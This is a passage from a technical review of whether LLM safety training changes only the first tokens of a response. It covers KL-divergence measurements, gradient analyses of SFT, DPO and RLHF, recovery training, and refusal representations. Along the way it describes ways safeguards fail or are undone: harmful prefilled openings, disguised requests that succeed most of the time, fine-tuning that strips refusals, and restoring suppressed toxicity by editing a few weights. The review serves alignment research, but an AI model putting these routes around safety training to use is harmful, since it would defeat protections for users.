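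The push was not that small, though, since it multiplied each token's odds by about 148 at every step. This could also make the text repetitive or incoherent, and incoherent text is rarely harmful. The random tokens are a weak control for this because most tokens in a large vocabulary are extremely unlikely at any given point. A random token with a probability of one in ten million would rise to only about one in 70,000 after the boost. Fifty common words unrelated to refusal would be a better comparison.

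Blocking the safety tokens had much less effect, raising the rate of harmful output by 8 points. Nearly 60 percent of outputs were still not harmful. All the reported rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 responses per condition. With that many, an 8-point difference between two separate samples could be due to chance. Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that the aligned model's safety depends strongly on these tokens, but they blocked the tokens in the base model, so the experiment doesn't test that directly.

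It also does not test where in the answer the change occurs, because the scores are averaged over the whole answer and the intervention was applied at every step. Words such as "I" and "cannot" are common at the start of refusals, so they would rank high whether the change was confined to the opening or made them more likely throughout.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of a token's position from that of the token itself. For each token type, it takes the average divergence where that token occurs and subtracts the average divergence of all tokens at those positions. If "cannot" has a high average divergence only because it usually comes early, the result will be close to zero. Applying this to Qwen2.5's safety tokens would show how much of their divergence comes from their position.

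### How the choice of text and comparison affects the result

Per-token KL depends on the text it is measured on. Lin and colleagues used the tuned model's own answers. Late in a refusal, both models are predicting the next token of a refusal already in progress, which the base model will probably continue. The divergence would therefore be low even if the tuned model could switch from a harmful answer to a refusal at any point. So measurements on refusals alone can't distinguish shallow training from deep training.

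The harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used test this, because the tuned model could continue or turn back at every position. But a different model wrote those answers, and Llama 2 Chat might predict its own harmful answers differently. The chat models' tendency to continue harmful text makes it less likely that the result is due only to the wording.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, found a change that extended further into the response, using a third kind of text. They fine-tuned base models on general instructions and on harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with answers that explain the safe and unsafe readings of each prompt. They measured KL divergence over 1,000 refusals from their own dataset. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence stayed high beyond the first five tokens and was well above that of the official instruct versions. The divergence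 for Qwen2.5 7B also stayed above that of its official version.

They interpret this as deeper alignment, but another explanation seems at least as likely. The fine-tuned models had learned to answer prompts like these, but the fixed text consisted of refusals. High divergence late in a refusal may therefore reflect a learned tendency not to refuse harmless requests. That tendency is useful, but it is different from the ability to stop partway through a harmful answer.

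Where the divergence appears also depends on the comparison model, because a tuned model differs from its base model in style and format as well as safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. The model's divergence from an otherwise similar model fine-tuned without the safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Both fine-tuned models differ sharply from the base model from the first token and stay different throughout, because the base model starts answering immediately. Only the comparison between the two fine-tuned models isolates the effect of safety training, and most released chat models have no counterpart without that training.

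The direction of the divergence is a further choice. KL is not symmetric, and Zhang and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, measure the tuned model from the base model. This version weights each token by its probability in the tuned model. It is therefore sensitive to new behaviour and much less so to suppressed behaviour. Suppose the base model gives probability $p$ to a harmful token, and training removes that token completely and scales up the others in proportion. Then

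$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{base}) = -\ln(1-p), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{tuned}) = \infty$$

With $p = 0.1$, the first value is only 0.105. A model could learn never to write the one token that makes a later step dangerous, and a graph of the usual measure would hardly show it.

Reversing the direction does not always shift the measured change away from the first token. In the two-token example, the reversed measure is 2.63 at the first position and 0.01 at the second. The self-distillation paper averages the two directions, so its measure responds to both kinds of change. Reporting the directions separately would be more informative, because it would show whether training mainly added refusals or removed harmful continuations.

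### Which stage produces the pattern

Qi and colleagues compared base models with finished chat models. Llama 2 Chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison shows their combined effect, which very different training histories could produce. The first three figures in the table are invented probabilities, in percent, that a model starts its response by refusing.

| Stage that makes most of the change | Base / SFT / final | KL, SFT from base | KL, final from SFT | KL, final from base |
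|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20 / 90 / 98 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 1.48 |
| Preference tuning | 20 / 30 / 98 | 0.03 | 1.09 | 1.48 |

Comparing only the endpoints gives just the last column, which is identical in the two cases. The values for the separate stages don't add up to the value in that column, so researchers can't recover a missing stage by subtraction and need the intermediate checkpoint.

In Lin and colleagues' results on general instructions, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, which were tuned with SFT but not RLHF, had about as low a share of shifted tokens as Llama 2 Chat, which had both. So RLHF isn't necessary for a tuned model to stay close to its base model on most tokens. But these models had different developers and data, and the share of shifted tokens doesn't show where in the response the shifts occur.

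*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the effect of a single stage. It compares a Llama 3 8B model trained with several rounds of DPO with its own SFT checkpoint, using 1,000 general instructions. The divergence between the two was high in the early tokens and fell as the response went on. DPO can therefore produce a change concentrated near the start of a response even after SFT has made its own change. However, the instructions were not designed to test responses to harmful requests, so the result may reflect how the model opens an ordinary answer.

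The same paper also trained models on shortened preference pairs. When DPO used only the first half of each response, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.5 to 25.2 percent, slightly above the 24.9 percent reached with full responses. The gain disappeared when DPO used only the first quarter (21.1 percent), so the useful signal comes early in a response but not in the first few tokens alone.

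Judging whether a response is safe may require less text than judging its general quality. When Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained a reward model on the first quarter of each response in one dataset, its accuracy on safety comparisons fell only from 82.2 to 80.3 percent, while its accuracy on chat comparisons fell from 80.7 to 59.8 percent. On two other datasets, accuracy on safety comparisons fell by 6 to 7 points, so the pattern is not consistent across datasets.

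Preference tuning with pairs chosen for safety also provides some evidence. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tests POET, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to the beginnings of responses. On AdvBench, the share of safe responses rose from 45.2 percent with ordinary DPO to 82.1 percent with POET for a Mistral 7B base model, and from 78.3 to 87.3 percent for Llama 3 8B. The paper's explanation is that safe and unsafe answers usually differ from the start. This is plausible, but safety rates for whole responses cannot show which tokens changed.

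For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the closest evidence comes from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) follows Qwen2.5-Math 7B through training, using the final model's answers as the fixed text. As the model diverged further from its starting point, the divergence became more concentrated in a small subset of tokens, while most predictions changed little. Those tokens need not come at the beginning, and the experiment did not examine refusal.

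No published study appears to report per-token KL divergence on harm probes for successive SFT, preference-tuned and RLVR checkpoints of one model, although such checkpoints are available. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages of Tülu 3.1, a later version of Tülu 3, but it examines the models' internal representations rather than their next-token predictions.

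The missing experiment would score the same harmful answers and refusals with every checkpoint of a family such as Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, and measure the divergence at each token position from both the base model and the previous stage. If the peak in the first few tokens appeared at SFT and hardly changed afterwards, preference tuning would have little to do with the change being concentrated there. If DPO raised the divergence late in harmful answers, it would be extending the change to later tokens, an effect that refusal rates can't measure.

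## Why training might change mainly the first tokens

If safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, the cause may lie in the training data or the training objective. Developers can fill a gap in the data with better examples, but more examples may not help if the objective is the cause.

### Missing examples of recovery

Qi and colleagues argue that training almost never shows a model how to stop and refuse after starting a harmful answer. People who write refusals for SFT have no reason to write half of a harmful answer first, so the refusals in the data begin at the first token.

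RLHF could in principle fill this gap, because a response that starts to help and then refuses should score better than one that keeps helping. But the model has to write such a response before training can reward it. Suppose a developer samples one response to each of 10,000 harmful prompts. A model that starts to help 45 percent of the time has 4,500 chances to refuse partway through, while one that starts to help 0.1 percent of the time has 10. If the second model does so in one of those 10 responses, training has only one such response to reward. The argument is therefore strongest when RLHF starts from a checkpoint that already refuses.

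*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) supports the premise about sampling. It compares two 7-billion-parameter base models with their chat versions after the same reinforcement learning. In one environment, the base models learned to exploit the task in harmful ways, while chat models of that size learned little or no such behavior. The paper's explanation is that safety training makes harmful outputs too rare for reinforcement learning to reinforce. By the same logic, a model would rarely produce the bad starts it could learn to recover from, though the experiment did not test recovery. The effect of safety training also depended on the environment.

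Qi and colleagues' recovery training is better evidence, because adding the missing examples did teach the model to turn back.

This explanation fits DPO less well. The rejected response in a safety pair can be a complete harmful answer, so training includes harmful text that the model would rarely write. DPO lowers the probability of each harmful token, given the text before it. But neither response switches from harmful text to a refusal, so the model has no example of what to write instead.

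### Later tokens the base model already predicts

The missing examples explain why a model doesn't learn to switch to a refusal after it starts to comply, but not why SFT, which trains on every token, would leave most of an ordinary refusal unchanged. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose that the base model can already predict how a refusal continues, so SFT has little to change after the opening.

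They call this tendency to continue in the same vein autoregressive consistency. Their formal assumption covers both refusals and harmful answers to harmful prompts. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is nearly certain of every next token:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_i$. The softmax Jacobian $A$ is the table of how much each probability changes when each logit changes slightly. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, which gives the bound

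$$\|A\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(A^2) \le \operatorname{tr}(A) = 1-\sum_i p_i^2 \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If a model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes in the logits hardly move its probabilities.

Suppose $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. The late tokens of a response of length $T$ then contribute at most

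$$(T-t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient of the SFT loss, which is the direction and size of the push on the weights. The DPO gradient is a weighted difference between the same kind of terms for the preferred and rejected responses, so a similar bound applies. Lyu and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO, when they start from the base model, mainly change the early tokens.

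The SFT loss for a correct token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$.

| Probability of the correct token | Change in probability per unit of logit, $p(1-p)$ | Size of the loss gradient, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Training pushes up an unexpected first token of a refusal, with probability 0.05, 19 times as strongly as a predictable later token with probability 0.95. The two probabilities are equally hard to move, but the loss gradients differ because the loss is logarithmic and so penalizes unlikely tokens heavily.

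### What happens when later probabilities are near 0.5

Lyu and colleagues tested their assumption on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the instructions, refusals and harmful answers from Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5, well below the near-certainty they had assumed.

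They call this a soft version of autoregressive consistency and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because many wordings can express the same thing. This is a fair defence of the idea that the base model keeps refusing once it has started, but not of the bound, which depends on the probability of the exact token. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is only that $\|A\|_F^2$ is below 1, which is true for any set of probabilities.

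Small gradients on many later tokens can also add up. If the first five tokens of a 100-token refusal each have a probability of 0.05, their gradient sizes total 4.75. The other 95 tokens also total 4.75 if each has a probability of 0.95. If their average probability is 0.5 instead, they total 47.5, ten times as much as the first five.

Adding the sizes assumes that every token pushes the weights in the same direction. If the pushes were instead perpendicular, and equally strong per unit of logit gradient, those from the first five tokens would have a combined size of about 2.1. Those from the later tokens would combine to about 0.5 if each token had a probability of 0.95, or about 4.9 if each had a probability of 0.5. So the first five tokens could still dominate if the later ones were nearly certain, but not if their probabilities were 0.5.

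Training may change the opening of a refusal more than the rest because refusals often share their first words and then differ. Across a whole dataset, the updates from the opening words may reinforce one another, while those from later words partly cancel. Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not include this effect.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples. The loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. This fits the argument that surprising openings dominate the gradient, but the training ran in the opposite direction, from refusing to complying. Measuring gradients during SFT of a base model on refusals would test the argument more directly.

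The theorem also requires the total change to the weights to be small. Suppose the base model gives each late token a probability of at least 0.95, and training may change the late predictions by at most 0.05. If the weights affect early and late logits equally strongly, the theorem's conditions limit the change in the first token's probabilities to about 0.07 on the same scale. Raising the chance of refusing from 20 to 98 percent is a change of about 1.1, so the theorem covers it only if the weights affect early logits at least 17 times as strongly as late ones. Late predictions might also stay close to the base model's under larger updates, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

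It does explain why the base model learns little from SFT about tokens it can already predict almost perfectly, such as the end of a stock phrase. It does not show that everything after the opening should stay close to the base model. It also does not explain the lack of recovery, because even a strong gradient late in a refusal mostly teaches the model how to word a refusal it has already begun.

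### The incomplete-learning account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that safety training starts to change the whole response but leaves the change incomplete. They attribute this to two features of autoregressive training: later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient, and early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

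The claim about dilution is doubtful. During SFT, every position has its own term in the loss, and a transformer, the usual type of language model, passes every position through the same layers. The dilution argument also isn't specific to safety, so it should apply to pretraining too, but the base models that Lyu and colleagues tested predicted later tokens better than early ones.

Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished learning by counting base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In the first three positions, they found 45 such tokens after a harmful request with a harmful beginning and 30 for ordinary instructions. From about the sixteenth token onwards, the counts were 35 and 25.

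These counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. If training had left a position unchanged, the two models would agree there and the count would be zero. Successful training also creates base-favoured tokens whenever it makes a harmful token less likely. The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the chat model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

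While Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated its responses, Bach and colleagues also lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured. For responses that started with a harmful four-token opening, this reduced the share that were harmful from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Each penalty depended on the difference between the chat and base models' logits, so it would have been zero if the models had been identical after the opening. Safety training must therefore have left some useful difference beyond the fourth token, although that difference could be limited to the next few tokens.

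They then trained models to suppress these tokens. When Llama 2 7B Chat had to continue a harmful beginning, this training reduced its rate of harmful responses from 23.0 to 0.5 percent. Training on the recovery examples from Qi and colleagues reduced it to 0.8 percent in the same test. Ordinary next-token training on suitable examples was therefore almost as effective as the specialized method. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that autoregressive training inherently gives later positions too little signal, and it supports the explanation that suitable examples were missing from the training data.

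### Rewards for whole responses

For RLHF, the objective may make the data problem worse. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses a model trained to reduce expected harm, with the usual KL penalty. Let $H(y)$ be the harm of a complete response, from 0 to 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the first $t$ tokens are known. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

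A token position contributes to the training gradient only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. Young proves that positions after the "harm horizon", the point at which the response's harmfulness is already determined, contribute nothing. On this analysis, better optimization cannot extend the safety training to those later positions, because the objective provides no gradient there.

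In the example of the neighbour's shed, suppose that instructions have harm 1, while refusing or turning back has harm 0. If the model starts to help, it turns back 10 percent of the time and otherwise gives instructions. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to each of two logits, one for refusing at the start and one for turning back later.

| Chance of refusing at the first token | Gradient for refusing at the start | Gradient for turning back |
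|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| 98% | 0.018 | 0.002 |

At first, training pushes the model to refuse at the start only twice as strongly as it pushes the model to turn back after starting to help. Once the model refuses 98 percent of the time, the first push is about ten times as strong as the second. The push to turn back weakens because the model so rarely starts to help, which is the sampling problem that Qi and colleagues described.

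The example has no harm horizon at the first token, because the model can still turn back. Real responses are often like this, since a response that offers to help and then breaks off may do no harm. Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment is therefore too strong as a general conclusion. The same paper has a weaker but more realistic result, which is that the less a position affects the expected harm, the smaller its maximum possible contribution to the gradient.

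Young supports the argument with proofs rather than experiments. The proofs assume a fixed measure of harm, whereas RLHF uses a learned reward model that makes mistakes. The main proof also treats each position as if it had its own parameters. In a real model all positions share parameters, so training the first tokens can also change later predictions. Young shows that changes beyond the harm horizon are unrelated to harm, and predicts that a chat model may differ from its base model late in a harmful answer without being any more likely to switch to a refusal.

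KL divergence late in a response therefore isn't enough to show that a model has learned to recover. Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 early in responses and 0.5 later for Llama 3.1 8B, so its later predictions still differed from the base model's. Measuring the chance of recovery at the same positions in both models would test Young's prediction.

Young proposes penalizing the model whenever it fails to recover after a harmful beginning. Past the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty is to add a fixed amount to the log odds of a token that starts a recovery. This helps much more if the model already has some tendency to recover. If the amount is 3, a 10 percent chance of recovery rises to about 69 percent, but a 0.1 percent chance rises only to about 2 percent.

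### DPO from a checkpoint that already refuses

Lyu and colleagues analyse DPO only when it starts from the base model. Developers usually start it from an SFT checkpoint, as they did for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Starting there changes which tokens DPO pushes hardest.

The table gives invented probabilities for one safety pair and the size of the gradient, $1-p$, at the logit of the token in the response. It omits the weight that DPO gives to the whole pair because that weight is the same in both cases at the start of training.

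| Token | Starting from base | Starting from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the preferred refusal | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.05 |
| First token of the rejected harmful answer | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.03 → 0.97 |
| Typical later token in either response | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

When DPO starts from the base model, it pushes hardest to make the opening of the refusal more likely. If it starts from the SFT checkpoint instead, the strongest push is to lower the probability of the harmful answer's opening, which is already rare. DPO measures progress relative to the checkpoint it starts from, so it keeps pushing even if the model already refuses. The effect on an ordinary test may be small, because cutting the chance of a harmful opening from 3 to 0.3 percent can prevent harmful answers in at most 2.7 percent of responses.

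Unlike SFT on refusals, DPO also pushes down the probability of the later tokens in the harmful answer. This could make the model less likely to continue that answer, but won't necessarily make it refuse. When a gradient step lowers one token's logit, it raises the other logits in proportion to those tokens' current probabilities. A synonym that continues the harmful answer may therefore gain much more than a word that would start a refusal.

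The pair can have another unwanted effect. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that losses like DPO's can raise or lower the probabilities of both responses together. They call this gradient entanglement. If $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, a small DPO step changes the preferred one's log probability in proportion to

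$$\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

Suppose $g_c$ has length 4, $g_r$ has length 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. Then $\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r = 16 - 6 = 10$, so the refusal becomes more likely. If earlier SFT has shortened $g_c$ to 1 and changed nothing else, the result is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the refusal becomes less likely even though it is the preferred response. In both cases the harmful answer also becomes less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses, safe or unsafe.

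SFT may not concentrate the gradient on the first tokens very much in practice, since the later tokens of a refusal can still contribute a good deal. The refusal and the harmful answer also compete at the first token, where raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could run DPO from an SFT checkpoint on pairs labelled for safety and record the gradients and probabilities of both responses at every token. They would also need to test whether the model switches to a refusal after a harmful beginning, because DPO could make the harmful answer less likely without teaching the model to do this.

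## Evidence that refusal can rest on more than the opening words

The case for shallow alignment rests on where in a response a tuned model differs from its base model. Much of the evidence against it is about something else, such as changes inside the network or resistance to later training. Researchers call all of these "depth", but a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Three meanings of depth

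Depth can mean how far into a response the changed behaviour reaches (position), how much training altered the processing that leads to an answer (internal change), or how much of the change survives further training (durability). A model with positional depth can still refuse after its response has begun with harmful content.

Suppose two developers train the same base model to refuse the request about the neighbour's shed. The table gives invented rates in percent.

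| Model | Refuses from the start | Turns back after starting to help | Refuses from the start after later training on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 10 | 96 |
| B | 98 | 95 | 40 |

Model A's refusals are shallow in position but durable, while model B's are deep in position but not durable. Both models get the same score on an ordinary refusal test. Neither row shows how much the model changed internally.

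Qi and colleagues produced something like model A when they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on summaries while penalizing changes to the first five tokens of its answers. The model kept most of its refusals. Nothing in that training taught it to stop complying partway through an answer, so its refusals became more durable without extending further into the answer.

### What SFT and DPO change inside a model

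Two studies from 2024 provide the early evidence on internal change. For *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language in which they controlled every example. Each input combines a task with an object, and its safety depends on the combination. In English, for example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The researchers trained a small transformer on the language, then trained it to follow instructions in it, and finally to answer unsafe inputs with a special "null" token that stood in for a refusal.

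For this last step they compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which trains on the preferred output while directly penalizing the unsafe one. They averaged the activations for safe inputs ($\mu_S$) and for unsafe inputs ($\mu_U$), then scored each input by its distance from the two averages:

$$\tau(x) = \|\mathbf{a}(x) - \mu_U\| - \|\mathbf{a}(x) - \mu_S\|$$

An input's score is its distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average, so a positive score means the input lies closer to the safe average. SFT, DPO and unlearning all separated safe inputs from unsafe ones, especially in later layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them more than SFT did. But DPO also separated them more with a higher learning rate than with a lower one, so part of the difference between methods may come from how much each one changed the weights.

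Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training, $W$, from the weights after it to get the change, $\Delta W$. This change acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones, and its output was almost at right angles to anything $W$ could produce. They then replaced the trained weights with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Setting $\alpha$ above 1, which exaggerates the change, made the SFT model considerably more robust without hurting its performance on safe inputs. In this setting, SFT had apparently changed the weights in a useful direction but not far enough, so it seems to differ from DPO more in degree than in kind.

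The experiment provides little evidence about position, because a refusal here is a null output with no wording to continue. Jain and colleagues also checked their results on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but those checks compared pretrained models with finished chat models, so they don't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Internal separation on plain inputs also didn't guarantee robustness, because disguised unsafe inputs could produce activations close to those of safe ones. The most effective kind of disguise succeeded 97.2 percent of the time against the DPO model trained at the higher rate.

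Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at DPO in a real but small model, OpenAI's GPT-2 medium. They measured toxic language rather than refusals. Part of each layer in such a model adds together many stored vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the amount of each depends on how well the current activations $\mathbf{x}$ match a trigger $\mathbf{k}_i$:

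$$\text{output} = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here the function $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Some of the stored vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. Lee and colleagues trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same sentence, then checked what had happened to those vectors.

They had hardly changed. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. DPO had made many tiny changes across the layers, which together moved the activations away from the triggers. For example, if $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i$ is 0.2, a toxic vector is active. Twenty changes of −0.02 each would lower the dot product to −0.2 and almost switch the vector off.

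| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, seven triggers strengthened | 0.458 | 23.3 |

Strengthening the triggers of only seven toxic vectors brought all the toxicity back without further raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. So although DPO's changes were spread through the whole network, they were easy to reverse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term favours many small changes over a few large ones because it keeps each weight close to its starting value.

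Both studies are now dated, and their models were small or artificial even by 2024 standards. GPT-2 also received DPO without any SFT first, and avoiding a swear word is a simpler task than declining a request. The studies showed that training can suppress a behaviour while leaving the means of producing it intact, but whether refusal in a chat model works this way is a question for later studies.

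### Signals of harm that do not lead to refusal

A chat model might encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests this on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the second position.

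Models' mistakes help separate harmfulness from refusal, because in these cases a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model went on to accept mostly had activations like those of other harmful requests. By the end of the template, their activations looked like those of harmless requests that the model accepted. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Steering gave consistent results. When asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, a model tended to say yes if its activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction, but still said no if they were pushed along the refusal direction.

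The same paper reports that further training to accept harmful requests hardly changed the model's internal representation of harmfulness. The model no longer refuses, but the signal that could have prompted refusal remains. That signal may come from pretraining rather than safety training, since Arditi and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from harmless instructions. If so, its survival would not show that safety training is durable, although it is sometimes read that way. Finding out where the signal comes from would require taking the same measurement at every checkpoint.

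Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, followed the two signals into the response. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals, and took differences:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}}$$

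They then scaled each difference to length 1. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some disguised requests produced no harmfulness signal while the model read the prompt, but the signal appeared while it wrote the harmful answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct behaved similarly. If this is right, the model has the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer, but usually continues. That fits the shallow view's claim about behaviour, but it also means training could use information already present in the model.

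This signal could also come from pretraining. Its measured strength may be inflated, because Chua and colleagues measured each kind of disguised request at the token where its signal was strongest.

They used the directions to train a model whose harmfulness signal should bring refusal with it. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. The loss is

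$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both should reach. With $m = 0.5$, a prompt that scores 0.6 on harm and 0.1 on refusal has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the refusal term. The two terms never refer to each other, so a single step raises whichever signal is too weak and does not tie them together. Chua and colleagues accept this, and argue that the link forms indirectly as training repeats and they re-estimate the directions. Afterwards, the directions did point more nearly the same way in the trained layers.

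Average success of disguised requests fell by a factor of 4.67 for the Llama model and 4.75 for the Qwen model, and over-refusal fell slightly too. The full loss also includes ordinary training on refusals, so these figures don't isolate the effect of linking the signals. Safety training may change outputs without fully changing representations. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this idea as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, which seems the right level of confidence.

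### Training refusal at any point in the answer

Testing whether a model can refuse later in a response requires looking at how it behaves after a harmful start. Qi and colleagues taught a finished chat model to recover from such a start, which left open whether SFT could teach a base model to do the same. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trained base models directly. They first confirmed that ordinary refusals come early. In Llama 3 8B Instruct and 70B Instruct, 99.5 percent of refusals contained a refusal phrase within the first five tokens.

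Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, uses a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{"sorry"} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The left-hand term resembles the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, in which a refusal follows a random length of harmful text. The sum also trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position of the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives the model 200 chances to learn to switch to refusal instead of one.

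Yuan and colleagues trained models on 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests, with each request paired with both a refusal and a harmful answer. The comparison models had standard SFT with 6,000 safety examples, so they were also trained on refusals. Across six kinds of attack, the average success rate against Llama 3 70B was 70.6 percent after standard SFT and 8.8 percent after the new training. For Mistral's 8×7B model, the six published scores for each method average 77.1 and 12.6 percent. The paper's text gives 79.1 and 8.7 percent instead, but the improvement is large either way.

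In one example, the model begins to offer help with opening a fake bank account, then apologizes and refuses in the next sentence. Shallowly aligned models lack this behaviour, which came from SFT with different examples and an added term in the loss. Average scores on mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions changed by half a point or less. None of the three tests includes harmless requests that look harmful, so they would not detect a model that stops writing a crime story because the plot has turned violent.

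### Why divergence late in a response is hard to read

As Young's analysis of RLHF implies, a high per-token KL divergence late in an answer does not necessarily mean that a model can recover. The invented probabilities below, in percent, are for the next step after 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Model | Continue plainly | Continue in a softer tone | Refuse | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
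| Base | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned for style | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Tuned to turn back | 70 | 7 | 23 | 0.53 |

The two tuned models diverge from the base model by almost the same amount, but one gives harmful help more politely and the other now has a substantial chance of stopping.

The opposite mistake gets less attention. A low late divergence can hide a great deal of recovery, because a model has a fresh chance to stop at every token. Suppose a base model has a 0.1 percent chance of switching to a refusal at each token of a harmful answer, and training raises this to 3 percent. Over 100 tokens, the chance of stopping at some point is

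$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 10\%, \qquad 1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

The divergence at each position would be only about 0.07, which is barely visible on a graph that peaks above 1. A flat line after the fifth token is therefore weaker evidence of shallow alignment than it looks. Direct tests of what a model writes after a harmful start, like those of Qi and colleagues, are better evidence.

### Decisions made before the answer begins

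Reasoning models write hundreds of tokens before the answer starts, so it is less clear which words count as the opening. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Qwen3 8B, and two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five reasoning traces and then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

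Whether a model refuses can depend on which trace it writes, not only on the prompt. If a prompt has two traces, one that always leads to refusal and one that always leads to compliance, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 over all the answers and 0 within each trace. Many prompts in all four models came close to this pattern.

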